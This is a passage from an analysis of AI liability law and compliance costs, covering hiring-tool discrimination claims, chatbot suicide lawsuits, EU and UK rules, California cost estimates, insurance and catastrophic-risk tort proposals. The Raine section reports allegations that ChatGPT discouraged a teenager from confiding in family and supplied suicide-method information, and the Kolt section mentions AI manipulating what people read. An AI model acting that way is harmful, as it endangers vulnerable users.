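Even if the applicant could prove everything so far, she would still need to show a kind of loss that courts recognize. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had compared people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because the agency had sent only their reports to another business. In the Court's view, the false label in the agency's files hadn't harmed the other 6,332. Workday similarly argues that no member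 of the age collective has shown an injury that she can trace to its software.

German law treats the discriminatory process as the injury. An applicant can claim up to three months' salary from an employer that discriminated against her, even if she wouldn't have got the job in a fair process. Under EU rules, once she proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. She no longer needs to show that she was one of the 600. But the compensation can bear little relation to the harm. If the job paid €3,000 a month and all 7,600 rejected applicants won the maximum, the employer would owe €68.4 million for bias that cost applicants €600,000. In practice very few would sue, so employers are still more likely to pay too little than too much. The claim is also against the employer, which may know less about the tool than the vendor does.

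The GDPR lets Europeans claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss when a company misuses their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach of the rules isn't enough on its own. A claimant must prove she suffered distress, but it needn't reach any minimum level of seriousness.

### Chatbots and suicide

The families who sue over suicides avoid several of these obstacles. They know which company made the chatbot, they may have the messages, and every legal system treats a death as a loss. Their cases are mostly about whether the product was defective and caused the death.

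Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the service wasn't a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

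The ruling was important because US courts have been slow to treat software as a product. But it doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court will review it. In January 2026 the companies told the court they had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. The companies didn't disclose the terms.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parties dispute whether ChatGPT caused a user's death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They say that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI did not intervene even though its monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his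 death. It says that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms by bypassing its safeguards. No verdict or settlement has been publicly reported.

A jury in *Raine* could go through the messages one by one, so the parents don't have to rely on averages as the job applicants do. But suicide has many causes, and courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, not the legal result of someone else's carelessness, unless the defendant had a special duty or could foresee it. The flagged messages matter because they are evidence that OpenAI could have known of the danger, and the flags exist only because it was monitoring for it.

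Lawyers have kept filing such cases. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on one brought by a woman who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI has a stronger defence when a user has harmed someone else. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

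These lawsuits may have led the companies to change their products before any judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. Regulators and senators were also pressing the companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Still, this is the best evidence so far that liability can make AI companies take more care. In these cases the victims were identifiable and the public was watching, which is rarely true when hiring software rejects applicants.

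### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its rules for cases like these in Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive imposes strict liability and counts software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. The only software it exempts is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

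It also sets out whom an injured person can sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, and in some cases the warehouse company that shipped the product. A seller that can't name any of these within a month is itself liable. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. None of these businesses can use a contract to avoid liability.

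The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive gives her several kinds of help:

| What the claimant shows | What the court does |
|---|---|
| Enough facts to make her claim plausible | Can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets |
| The company didn't disclose what the court ordered | Presumes a defect |
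| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Presumes a defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Presumes a defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Presumes that the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or a causal link is likely | Presumes the defect, the link or both |

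Suppose a surgical robot cuts an artery and the hospital can't tell whether the software or the surgeon was at fault. The patient could ask for the robot's logs. If the manufacturer withheld them, the court would presume that the robot was defective. It would also presume that the defect caused the injury, if such an injury was typical of the defect. The manufacturer could rebut these presumptions, but it would have to prove that the surgeon was to blame.

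The provision in the last row probably helps claimants more in some countries than in others. A German judge must normally be convinced of a fact, so a claimant who has to show only that a defect is likely has meaningfully less to prove. An Irish court already decides on the balance of probabilities, so the provision may change little there.

The presumption about safety requirements connects liability to the rules that apply before deployment. If a manufacturer skips a required safety test, later claimants can prove their case more easily, so the manufacturer has a reason to run the test even if no inspector ever visits. But until the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect, claimants can invoke only older requirements, such as those for medical devices.

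The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. A family in the Raines' position could use it. The rejected applicant can't, because the directive's preamble excludes discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss unless they come with one of the listed kinds of damage. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter for AI models that behave in ways their developers didn't expect, although member states may remove it in some circumstances.

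Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and they have moved at different speeds. In December 2025, for example, the German government approved a bill to replace the country's 1989 Product Liability Act. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't enforce the directive directly against a company. The court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and if she still has no remedy, she may have a claim against the state. The starting date will also cause disputes because AI companies constantly change their systems. A court may have to decide whether a 2027 update turned a 2025 chatbot into a new product.

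### The AI Liability Directive, which never became law

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the harms that this one leaves out. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI. The European Commission's milder proposal, in September 2022, left each country's rules on fault in place and changed only how claimants could prove their cases.

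The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. Its main innovation was a presumption that the company's fault had caused the system's output. To benefit from it, the claimant would have had to show that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, that this fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had led to her loss.

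This was aimed at the applicant's problem. If she had shown that the vendor never checked its training data for bias, a check the AI Act will require, the vendor might have had to prove that the omission made no difference to her ranking. She would have needed to persuade a judge that the omission was "reasonably likely" to have influenced her ranking, even though the chance of a different result was 8%. That is arguable, because bias can lower everyone's score without changing most outcomes. National law would still have decided whether a lost interview counted as damage, so she might have won on causation and received nothing.

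Industry groups and several governments thought the proposed AI Liability Directive was unnecessary alongside the Product Liability Directive. A 2024 study for the European Parliament instead recommended a broader regulation covering software in general. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member of the Parliament responsible for the file, objected that people harmed by AI would now depend on 27 different national systems. He was right about discrimination and financial loss, for which the chances of compensation still vary by country.

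Tran reads both directives as a sign that lawmakers accept that claimants start at a disadvantage, and looks at schemes that don't require claimants to identify who was at fault. Several countries compensate people injured by vaccines from a common fund. A similar fund, financed by a levy on vendors of hiring software, could pay rejected applicants small sums without 7,600 lawsuits. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless vendors the same amount, so it would give them no reason to improve. Tran also questions whether the public should help insure private companies when their products, unlike vaccines, don't clearly benefit everyone.

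### What the UK committee found about remedies

The UK is no longer in the EU and isn't bound by its new rules. After an inquiry lasting more than a year, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 that existing British law doesn't adequately protect people from AI. Many laws and regulators deal with parts of the problem, but no single body coordinates them, and the committee concluded that the gaps will leave some people harmed and without redress. It had heard of systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disadvantaged ethnic minorities most, and of others that flagged workers for discipline without good reason.

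The committee's sharpest criticism is that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these organisations have less money and are worse placed to spot the risks. An employer that bought the CV tool on the vendor's standard terms might have to compensate an applicant for a fault that it could neither see nor fix, while the vendor, which could fix the fault, would have little reason to do so.

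The committee based its conclusions mainly on what witnesses told it, in more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, rather than on a count of failed claims. The conclusions match what has happened in *Mobley* closely enough to be credible. The committee asked the government for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others, with strong penalties for organisations that damage people's rights. It also wanted better remedies, but didn't think they would be enough without duties that apply before anyone is harmed.

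## What each approach costs developers

Developers would pay for both the duties and the remedies that the UK committee wants. If duties apply before deployment, the vendor of a CV-screening tool pays for staff time, documentation and sometimes an outside auditor, and it may lose sales while it waits to deploy. It can plan for most of these costs, and it has to cover them whether its tool is fair or biased. With liability alone, it may pay nothing for years, but if an applicant sues, it has to pay lawyers, search its files for evidence and perhaps settle. Even vendors that are never sued may buy insurance or drop a product for fear of a lawsuit.

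Liability puts more of the cost on companies that cause harm than audits and assessments do, which is part of why Shavell thought it cheaper to run. But each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so a vendor with a fair tool can win and still lose a lot of money. What developers pay also differs from what society loses, because damages mostly move money from the vendor to the people it injured, while time spent on paperwork is a loss to everyone.

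### What the EU's rules might cost

Most arguments about the cost of the EU AI Act go back to one piece of research for the European Commission. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an AI system worth €170,000. They estimated that staff would need 343 hours a year to meet the requirements on training data, records, information for users, human oversight and accuracy. At €32 an hour, that comes to €10,977. They added €500 for data, €5,000 for security tests and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time:

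€10,977 + €500 + €5,000 + €12,800 = €29,277 a year

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost at 17% of the AI system's value. Their estimate for 2025 fell to €18,629, or 11%, when they allowed for work that companies already do. But most experts at their workshop thought the rate they used, €32 an hour, was too low for AI specialists. If staff cost twice as much, the total would be about €53,000, or 31%.

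A provider also needs a *quality management system*, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would spend €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and have a single product assessed. It would then spend €71,400 a year, mostly on one person's salary. These figures came largely from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who based them on medical devices. Philips makes products that the rules could cover, so it had an interest in the outcome. However, six of the 11 workshop participants who answered a survey thought his estimates were the most realistic.

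Outside auditors account for about a third of the initial cost. A CV vendor of this size could avoid this expense by assessing its own tool. By the same figures, it would pay about €125,000 to €225,000 at the start and €62,400 a year afterwards.

### Why an industry estimate was so much higher

The Center for Data Innovation used the same research to predict that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank whose funders include technology companies. CEPS, the research institute that led the original work, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all AI spending. The figures are consistent with that explanation. In the higher of the two forecasts by Renda and colleagues, EU companies invest about €182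 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31 billion.

But the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed would be 10% of all AI systems. On that assumption, and allowing for work that companies already do, the cost over the same five years is about €2.4 billion. Outside assessments would raise it to €4.4 billion. The 10% is a guess, but the Center's figure would be right only if every AI system were high-risk and no company already did any of the work.

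CEPS had a weaker case on small firms. The Center had said that a business with up to 50 employees could pay €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS objected that the original figures were €330,000 to start and €71,400 a year, but its own researchers had added them to get €401,450 for a company of 100 people. For a company of 50, they estimated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, so the Center's figure was about a quarter above the top of that range. Tech Monitor quoted an EU official as saying that €400,000 was the maximum for a company starting from scratch.

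The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of a quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, defended including it. Commission staff called its inclusion "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have such a system. That may be true of large manufacturers, but Renda and colleagues thought small companies were less likely to have one. Because the Act requires the system, companies without one would have to pay for it to comply.

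### Why the EU figures are still forecasts

No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, which won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of complying with unfinished rules for a hypothetical product. They left out the cost of launching late, which could be large for a product that needs an outside certificate. Companies also can't estimate the cost of some of the tests until the technical standards are finished.

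*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission first estimated that a company would pay at most €10,000. In November 2025, the Commission acknowledged that several of its early estimates could be too low.

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act that it said would save businesses money. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from measures for smaller companies, such as simpler documentation. But Niestadt's breakdown suggests that nearly all of the savings would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI. That change would save €222.75 million, while extending the simpler rules to mid-sized companies would save only €2.5 million. Postponing the high-risk rules would save another €68 million to €204 million, but companies will face those costs when the rules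 begin. The Commission called the changes technical and published no separate impact assessment for them.

Technology could also make the old estimates wrong. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, still cite the 17% and the €400,000, but they argue that software will have to take over most compliance work. In their design, one program checks an AI system against the law and another fixes any failures. If such programs worked, they could remove many of the 343 hours. Marino and Lane only propose the design and ways to test it, so this saving is a forecast too.

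### California's estimates before and after it narrowed its rules

California's official estimates cover a package of privacy rules, only part of which concerns AI. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours and cost $6,768. The rules on automated decisions would take a software developer four to six hours a day for 60 working days and cost $21,874 to $32,810.

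Both estimates are low in one respect, because they exclude work that Behnke and colleagues thought existing law already required. The researchers acknowledge that a complete risk assessment usually takes months and costs much more. They also didn't know how many companies the rules would affect, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law and took the average.

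California estimated that its whole package of rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year, including about $2 billion for cybersecurity audits and only about $1 billion for risk assessments and automated decisions. CalChamber (2025), which represents California businesses, argued that the state had "drastically underestimated" the costs, citing a consulting firm's report that CalChamber had released.

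The state then narrowed the rules, which cut the projected first-year cost by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, according to the National Law Review. California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives the longer-term figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole package over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Businesses under the automated-decision rules | About 30,500 (average of three guesses) | 5,233 |
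| Initial cost for a typical business | $7,045–122,666 | $6,058–63,133 |
| Later cost per year for a typical business | $26,015 | $19,750 |

Another official document, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, lists slightly higher costs per business, up to $65,312 at the start and $20,431 a year. Cybersecurity audits still account for 71% of the ten-year total. Risk assessments account for $621 million, and the automated-decision rules for $448 million, or about $8,600 a year for each business they cover.

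The state saved money on automated decisions mainly by exempting businesses. The rules now apply only when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in an important decision. An employer avoids them if a recruiter understands the CV tool's ranking, considers it alongside other information and has the authority to overrule it. The agency also removed a section that would have stopped companies from processing personal data when the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. It now describes weighing those risks and benefits as the goal of a risk assessment, so a rule that resembled a requirement for approval is now closer to a duty to assess.

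The official estimate of benefits doesn't help in judging the AI rules. The agency expects the package to save businesses $282 billion over ten years, but it attributes all of the savings to less cybercrime and none to the automated-decision rules. The estimate is also hard to trust because it rose from $186 billion after the agency had weakened and delayed the cybersecurity audits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business group, cited a state figure of $1.2 billion in direct costs in its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* and argued that the costs outweighed the benefits.

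### What California requires from 2027

White & Case's *CPPA finalizes rules on ADMT, risk assessments, and cybersecurity audits requirements* dates the rules' final approval to 23 September 2025. The automated-decision rules apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a business only if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, processes the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or gets more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

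Before such a business uses software to make an important decision about someone, it must tell them how the software works and how to opt out. If they later ask, it must explain how the software processed their data and what result it produced. It must also let them choose another process or appeal to a person who can change the decision. An employer needn't offer either option if it uses the tool only to judge whether applicants can do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. This gives employers a reason to have their CV tools tested, although no official has to approve the tests.

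Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess the risks of what they already do with personal data, and until 1 April 2028 to report to the agency. These duties fall on the employer that uses the CV tool, but the vendor will probably bear some of the cost because employers will ask it for information.

Colorado's rules start on the same day as California's, but Colorado published no comparable cost estimate. Crenshaw (2026) complained about the omission on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in October, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber wants a cost analysis and at least another year for businesses to prepare. It has an obvious interest in delay, but its complaint is fair, especially since Colorado's rules have no revenue minimum and so apply to small employers too. California's example suggests that publishing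 an estimate wouldn't end the argument, but it would give both sides specific figures to check.

### What companies have actually paid

Reliable prices for bias audits are hard to find because auditors seldom publish their fees and New York City doesn't require employers to disclose what they paid. Fees for similar work give a rough idea. Renda and colleagues found that European product assessors charged about €300 to €400 an hour. A French security certificate for IT products cost €25,000 to €35,000, and a Dutch one about €40,000. At those hourly rates, a bias audit that took two weeks, or 75 hours, would cost €22,500 to €30,000. An auditor who received clean data and only had to calculate the impact ratios would need much less time.

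Settlements are easier to find because courts and agencies often publish them. In 2023 iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its software had automatically rejected older applicants. In 2024 SafeRent, which sells software that scores rental applicants, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a discrimination case. Neither figure includes the company's own legal costs.

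In 2017, Hiscox reported on 1,214 closed employment claims against US companies with fewer than 500 employees. About a quarter had led to defence and settlement costs, which averaged $160,000. Hiscox sells insurance against these claims, so it benefits when employers worry about them. Few of the claims would have involved AI, and a case that needs experts to examine a model would probably cost more.

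Large developers can face much larger bills. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers for downloading pirated copies of their books. Copyright owners can claim a fixed sum for each work without proving what they lost. Job applicants have no such right, so the settlement doesn't reliably indicate what Workday might pay.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can turn the small chance of a ruinous lawsuit into a regular bill. Suppose the CV vendor has a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit that costs €1 million. The average cost is €20,000 a year, so an insurer might charge €30,000 to cover its expenses and profit too. The vendor could budget for this much as it does for an audit. If the insurer charged less to vendors that tested their tools, they would also have a financial reason to test.

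However, insurers have started to limit what they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses for use from January 2026 that insurers can add to a company's general liability policy. They exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content). W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, went further and drafted an "absolute" exclusion that covers almost any use of AI, for policies that insure against claims over company directors' actions and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to let them offer exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

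These clauses are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. The Verisk wording might not matter to the CV vendor, because a tool that only ranks people may not count as generative AI, and general liability policies often already exclude employment discrimination. The wording matters more to a chatbot company that a bereaved family might sue.

Some insurers do cover AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer AI liability insurance backed by Lloyd's of London insurers. These insurers have a reason to test a system before covering it, because they need to know how likely it is to fail. A developer could therefore face an audit before release even in a country that relied entirely on liability.

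Insurance exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A rich company that loses its cover has more reason to avoid mistakes because it has to pay for them itself. A small company may be unable to pay damages anyway, so losing its cover does less to make it careful. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to sell it.

### A small developer and a large one

The EU figures show how differently the same rules can affect two companies. Suppose a small developer and a large one each sell one CV tool and assess it themselves. The small developer has 50 employees, €5 million in annual revenue and no quality management system. The large one has €1 billion in revenue and a system it only has to update. The totals in the table include the yearly €29,277 and the cost of the quality management system, but not the outside audits.

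| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance in the first year | €185,000–260,000 | €141,000–161,000 |
| Share of revenue | 3.7–5.2% | About 0.015% |
| Compliance in each later year | €92,000 | €92,000 |
| Share of revenue | 1.8% | About 0.01% |
| One lawsuit that costs €1 million, as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.1% |

Renda and colleagues designed their formula for companies with up to 100 employees, so the estimate of the large developer's costs is probably too low. Even if the developer paid ten times as much, it would spend only about 0.16% of its revenue in the first year. The small developer might reasonably decide to make something else, as some companies told Renda and colleagues they would. Workshop participants suggested that small companies could share quality management systems, or that governments could subsidise their tests, as Singapore has done.

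Liability is cheaper for the small developer on average if lawsuits are rare. If a lawsuit costs €1 million, the developer would need about a 9% chance of being sued each year for liability to cost as much as its €92,000 annual compliance bill. But a single lawsuit could cost a fifth of its annual revenue, so it might prefer the predictable bill. It can't choose one over the other, because complying with the Act doesn't prevent lawsuits. The comparison also assumes that both companies face equally expensive lawsuits, but the large one probably has more users and more money to pay claims.

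California reduces this problem by exempting many small businesses. For a company with $28 million in revenue, the highest initial cost of $65,312 is about 0.23% of revenue. But someone who applies to a small employer gets fewer rights, even if the employer uses the same tool as a large one.

### Evidence on innovation

Nobody has yet measured how high-risk rules or liability affect AI innovation, so the best evidence comes from other industries. In a 2017 paper, the health economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the US Food and Drug Administration took about 7.2 months (34%) longer to approve the first high-risk medical device of a new type than later ones. She estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new device to market. Small companies were also less likely to be first in a new category.

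Reviews became much faster once the agency published clear guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that uncertainty about what evidence officials wanted caused much of the delay. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the extra time.

Stern's results apply fairly well to an approval gate for AI. They give a government good reason to publish its tests before requiring anyone to pass them, which the United States hasn't done for its frontier models. They apply much less to the CV vendor, which doesn't have to wait for an official under the EU Act. A seven-month delay would also hurt a frontier developer more than a device company if, as Ball says, competitors catch up with a new model within a few months.

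Liability can discourage innovation too. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small US company, Vitek, failed. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that new patents for implants then fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers.

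AI has similar supply chains, as in Tran's example of the medical chatbot. The company that supplied the underlying model might stop allowing medical uses if injured patients could sue it. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, so it lost little by leaving that market. A model developer may earn a lot from medical customers, and it can also make its model safer or limit how customers use it. The effect on AI could therefore be smaller, though liability can discourage careful companies as well as careless ones.

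Galasso and Luo also found evidence in the other direction. Their earlier paper, published in 2017, showed that inventors patented fewer medical devices when US states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment. Employers who feared discrimination claims might likewise pay more for a CV tool with good evidence of fairness.

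Studies of the GDPR found larger effects on small companies. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the law eliminated about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that venture capital deals for EU technology companies fell by about a quarter compared with those in the United States. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) estimated that the law reduced affected companies' profits by about 8%. Small technology companies lost more, while large ones lost little.

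These results support the pattern in the table, where the same duty costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue. They are weaker evidence of how many AI products the EU AI Act would eliminate. Many apps are free and earn almost nothing, so even a small cost can make them not worth keeping, whereas the CV vendor has paying customers. The GDPR also applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to certain uses. Because the GDPR combines duties before harm with fines and compensation afterwards, these studies can't show which of the two made companies leave the market.

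## Very large harms and the most capable models

A €1 million lawsuit would hurt the small CV vendor, but the vendor could probably pay. A frontier model could do more damage than any company could pay for, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by attacking the computers that run hospitals and power grids. California, New York and Illinois now have laws about such *catastrophic risks*, which they define as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

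### Disasters that nobody could pay for

Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm showed that a company has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, and that the developer has $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $1 million. A $20 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $500,000 in expected damages.

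The largest developers are rich enough that liability still matters for harms somewhat above the states' $1 billion threshold. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in its copyright settlement and stayed in business. But a pandemic could cost thousands of times that amount.

If an AI system killed everyone, there would be nobody left to bring a claim and no courts to hear it. After a smaller disaster, investigators might be unable to tell which model an attacker had used, or the developer might already be bankrupt. The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a global disaster, which gives them a personal reason to avoid one, but they would bear a tiny part of the harm and they get a large part of the profit from taking the risk.

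*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) also covers harms that build up slowly. A *black swan* is a rare, extreme event that people fail to prepare for. Kolt worries about AI systems that manipulate what people read, distort a society's values or destabilise its political institutions. Courts don't award damages for a weaker democracy, so liability could hardly deter that kind of harm. Kolt doubts that market forces will deal with such risks, and he thinks that the EU AI Act and the White House's AI Bill of Rights mainly target more immediate ones. He proposes five principles to guide regulators in what he calls "algorithmic preparedness".

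Rare disasters also weaken the case for waiting to see what goes wrong. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance of ten years without one. A government that waited for evidence would probably see none and might conclude that the technology was safe. Thierer could reply that the ten years would look the same if there were no danger, and that officials can't regulate everything they can imagine. Kolt's example of a neglected risk, the COVID-19 pandemic, only partly answers this, because pandemics had happened many times before and an AI disaster of that size never has.

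### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, thinks liability can still make developers careful. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that most of the expected harm from advanced AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He wants to change US tort law so that developers pay for this risk before a disaster happens.

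Weil would start with strict liability, so that an injured person wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless. US courts already apply strict liability to *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting with explosives. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, he suggests that courts could treat the training and release of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems the same way. This would help claimants a lot, because experts don't yet agree on what a careful frontier developer does.

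Strict liability alone wouldn't solve the problem of the developer with $10 billion, so Weil would also have courts award *punitive damages* when a developer's system causes a smaller accident that could have been a disaster. Courts add these damages to compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless behaviour.

Suppose the flaw that could cause the $1 trillion disaster also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $5 million of damage. Let *P* be the chance of the disaster, *H* the harm it would do, *a* the developer's assets and *q* the chance of the smaller accident. To make the developer bear the part of the risk that it could never pay for, a court would set punitive damages at

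*P* × (*H* − *a*) / *q* = 0.0001 × $990 billion / 0.01 = $9.9 billion

The developer then faces a 1% chance of paying $9.9 billion, which costs it $99 million on average. If the $20 million precaution halves the chance of both the accident and the disaster, it saves the developer about $50 million on average, so the developer buys it.

The third part of the proposal is compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk in which Weil planned to argue that the required cover should grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would increase the amount a developer could pay. But insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and none could cover $1 trillion. If no insurer would cover a model, its developer couldn't legally release it, so the rule would in effect require approval before release, with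 insurers as the regulators.

### Objections to relying on liability

The proposal depends on smaller accidents that give warning of a disaster. In the example, the smaller accident is 100 times as likely as the disaster, which keeps the punitive damages just within what the developer can pay. If it were only ten times as likely, the damages would be $99 billion, almost ten times what the developer owns. If a disaster came without any earlier accident, the developer would pay nothing in advance.

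A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it put the chance of the disaster at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $9.9 billion to $990 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, but it could choose precautions without settling on one estimate.

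A developer might also work hard to prevent small, embarrassing accidents and do little to prevent the disaster. Suppose a different precaution halves the chance of the smaller accident and leaves the disaster just as likely. It would save the developer almost $50 million in expected punitive damages and do almost nothing for the public. Replying to this objection, Weil agreed that companies could have "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots". He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the risk of the large one. This limit is sensible, but a judge would need to know a lot about AI safety to apply it. The formula could also cancel the developer's saving, because it doubles the damages when accidents become half as likely. But the damages would then rise to $19.8 billion, which the developer doesn't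 have.

The US Constitution may be the hardest obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are 1,980 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury can't punish a company for harm to people outside the case, who would include almost everyone hurt by the disaster. A legislature could replace the punitive damages with a fine that the state collects, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. These limits apply however dangerous AI is. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt the danger of AI or the politics of the reform, not from people who accept the danger and reject his solution.

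Other scholars think tort law should have a smaller role. In Lawfare, an online publication about law and security, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung call it a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They see its advantage as already covering almost everything. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, so a careless frontier developer can be liable even without legislation on AI. Safety regulations and industry standards would make this duty clearer, because courts consider them when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

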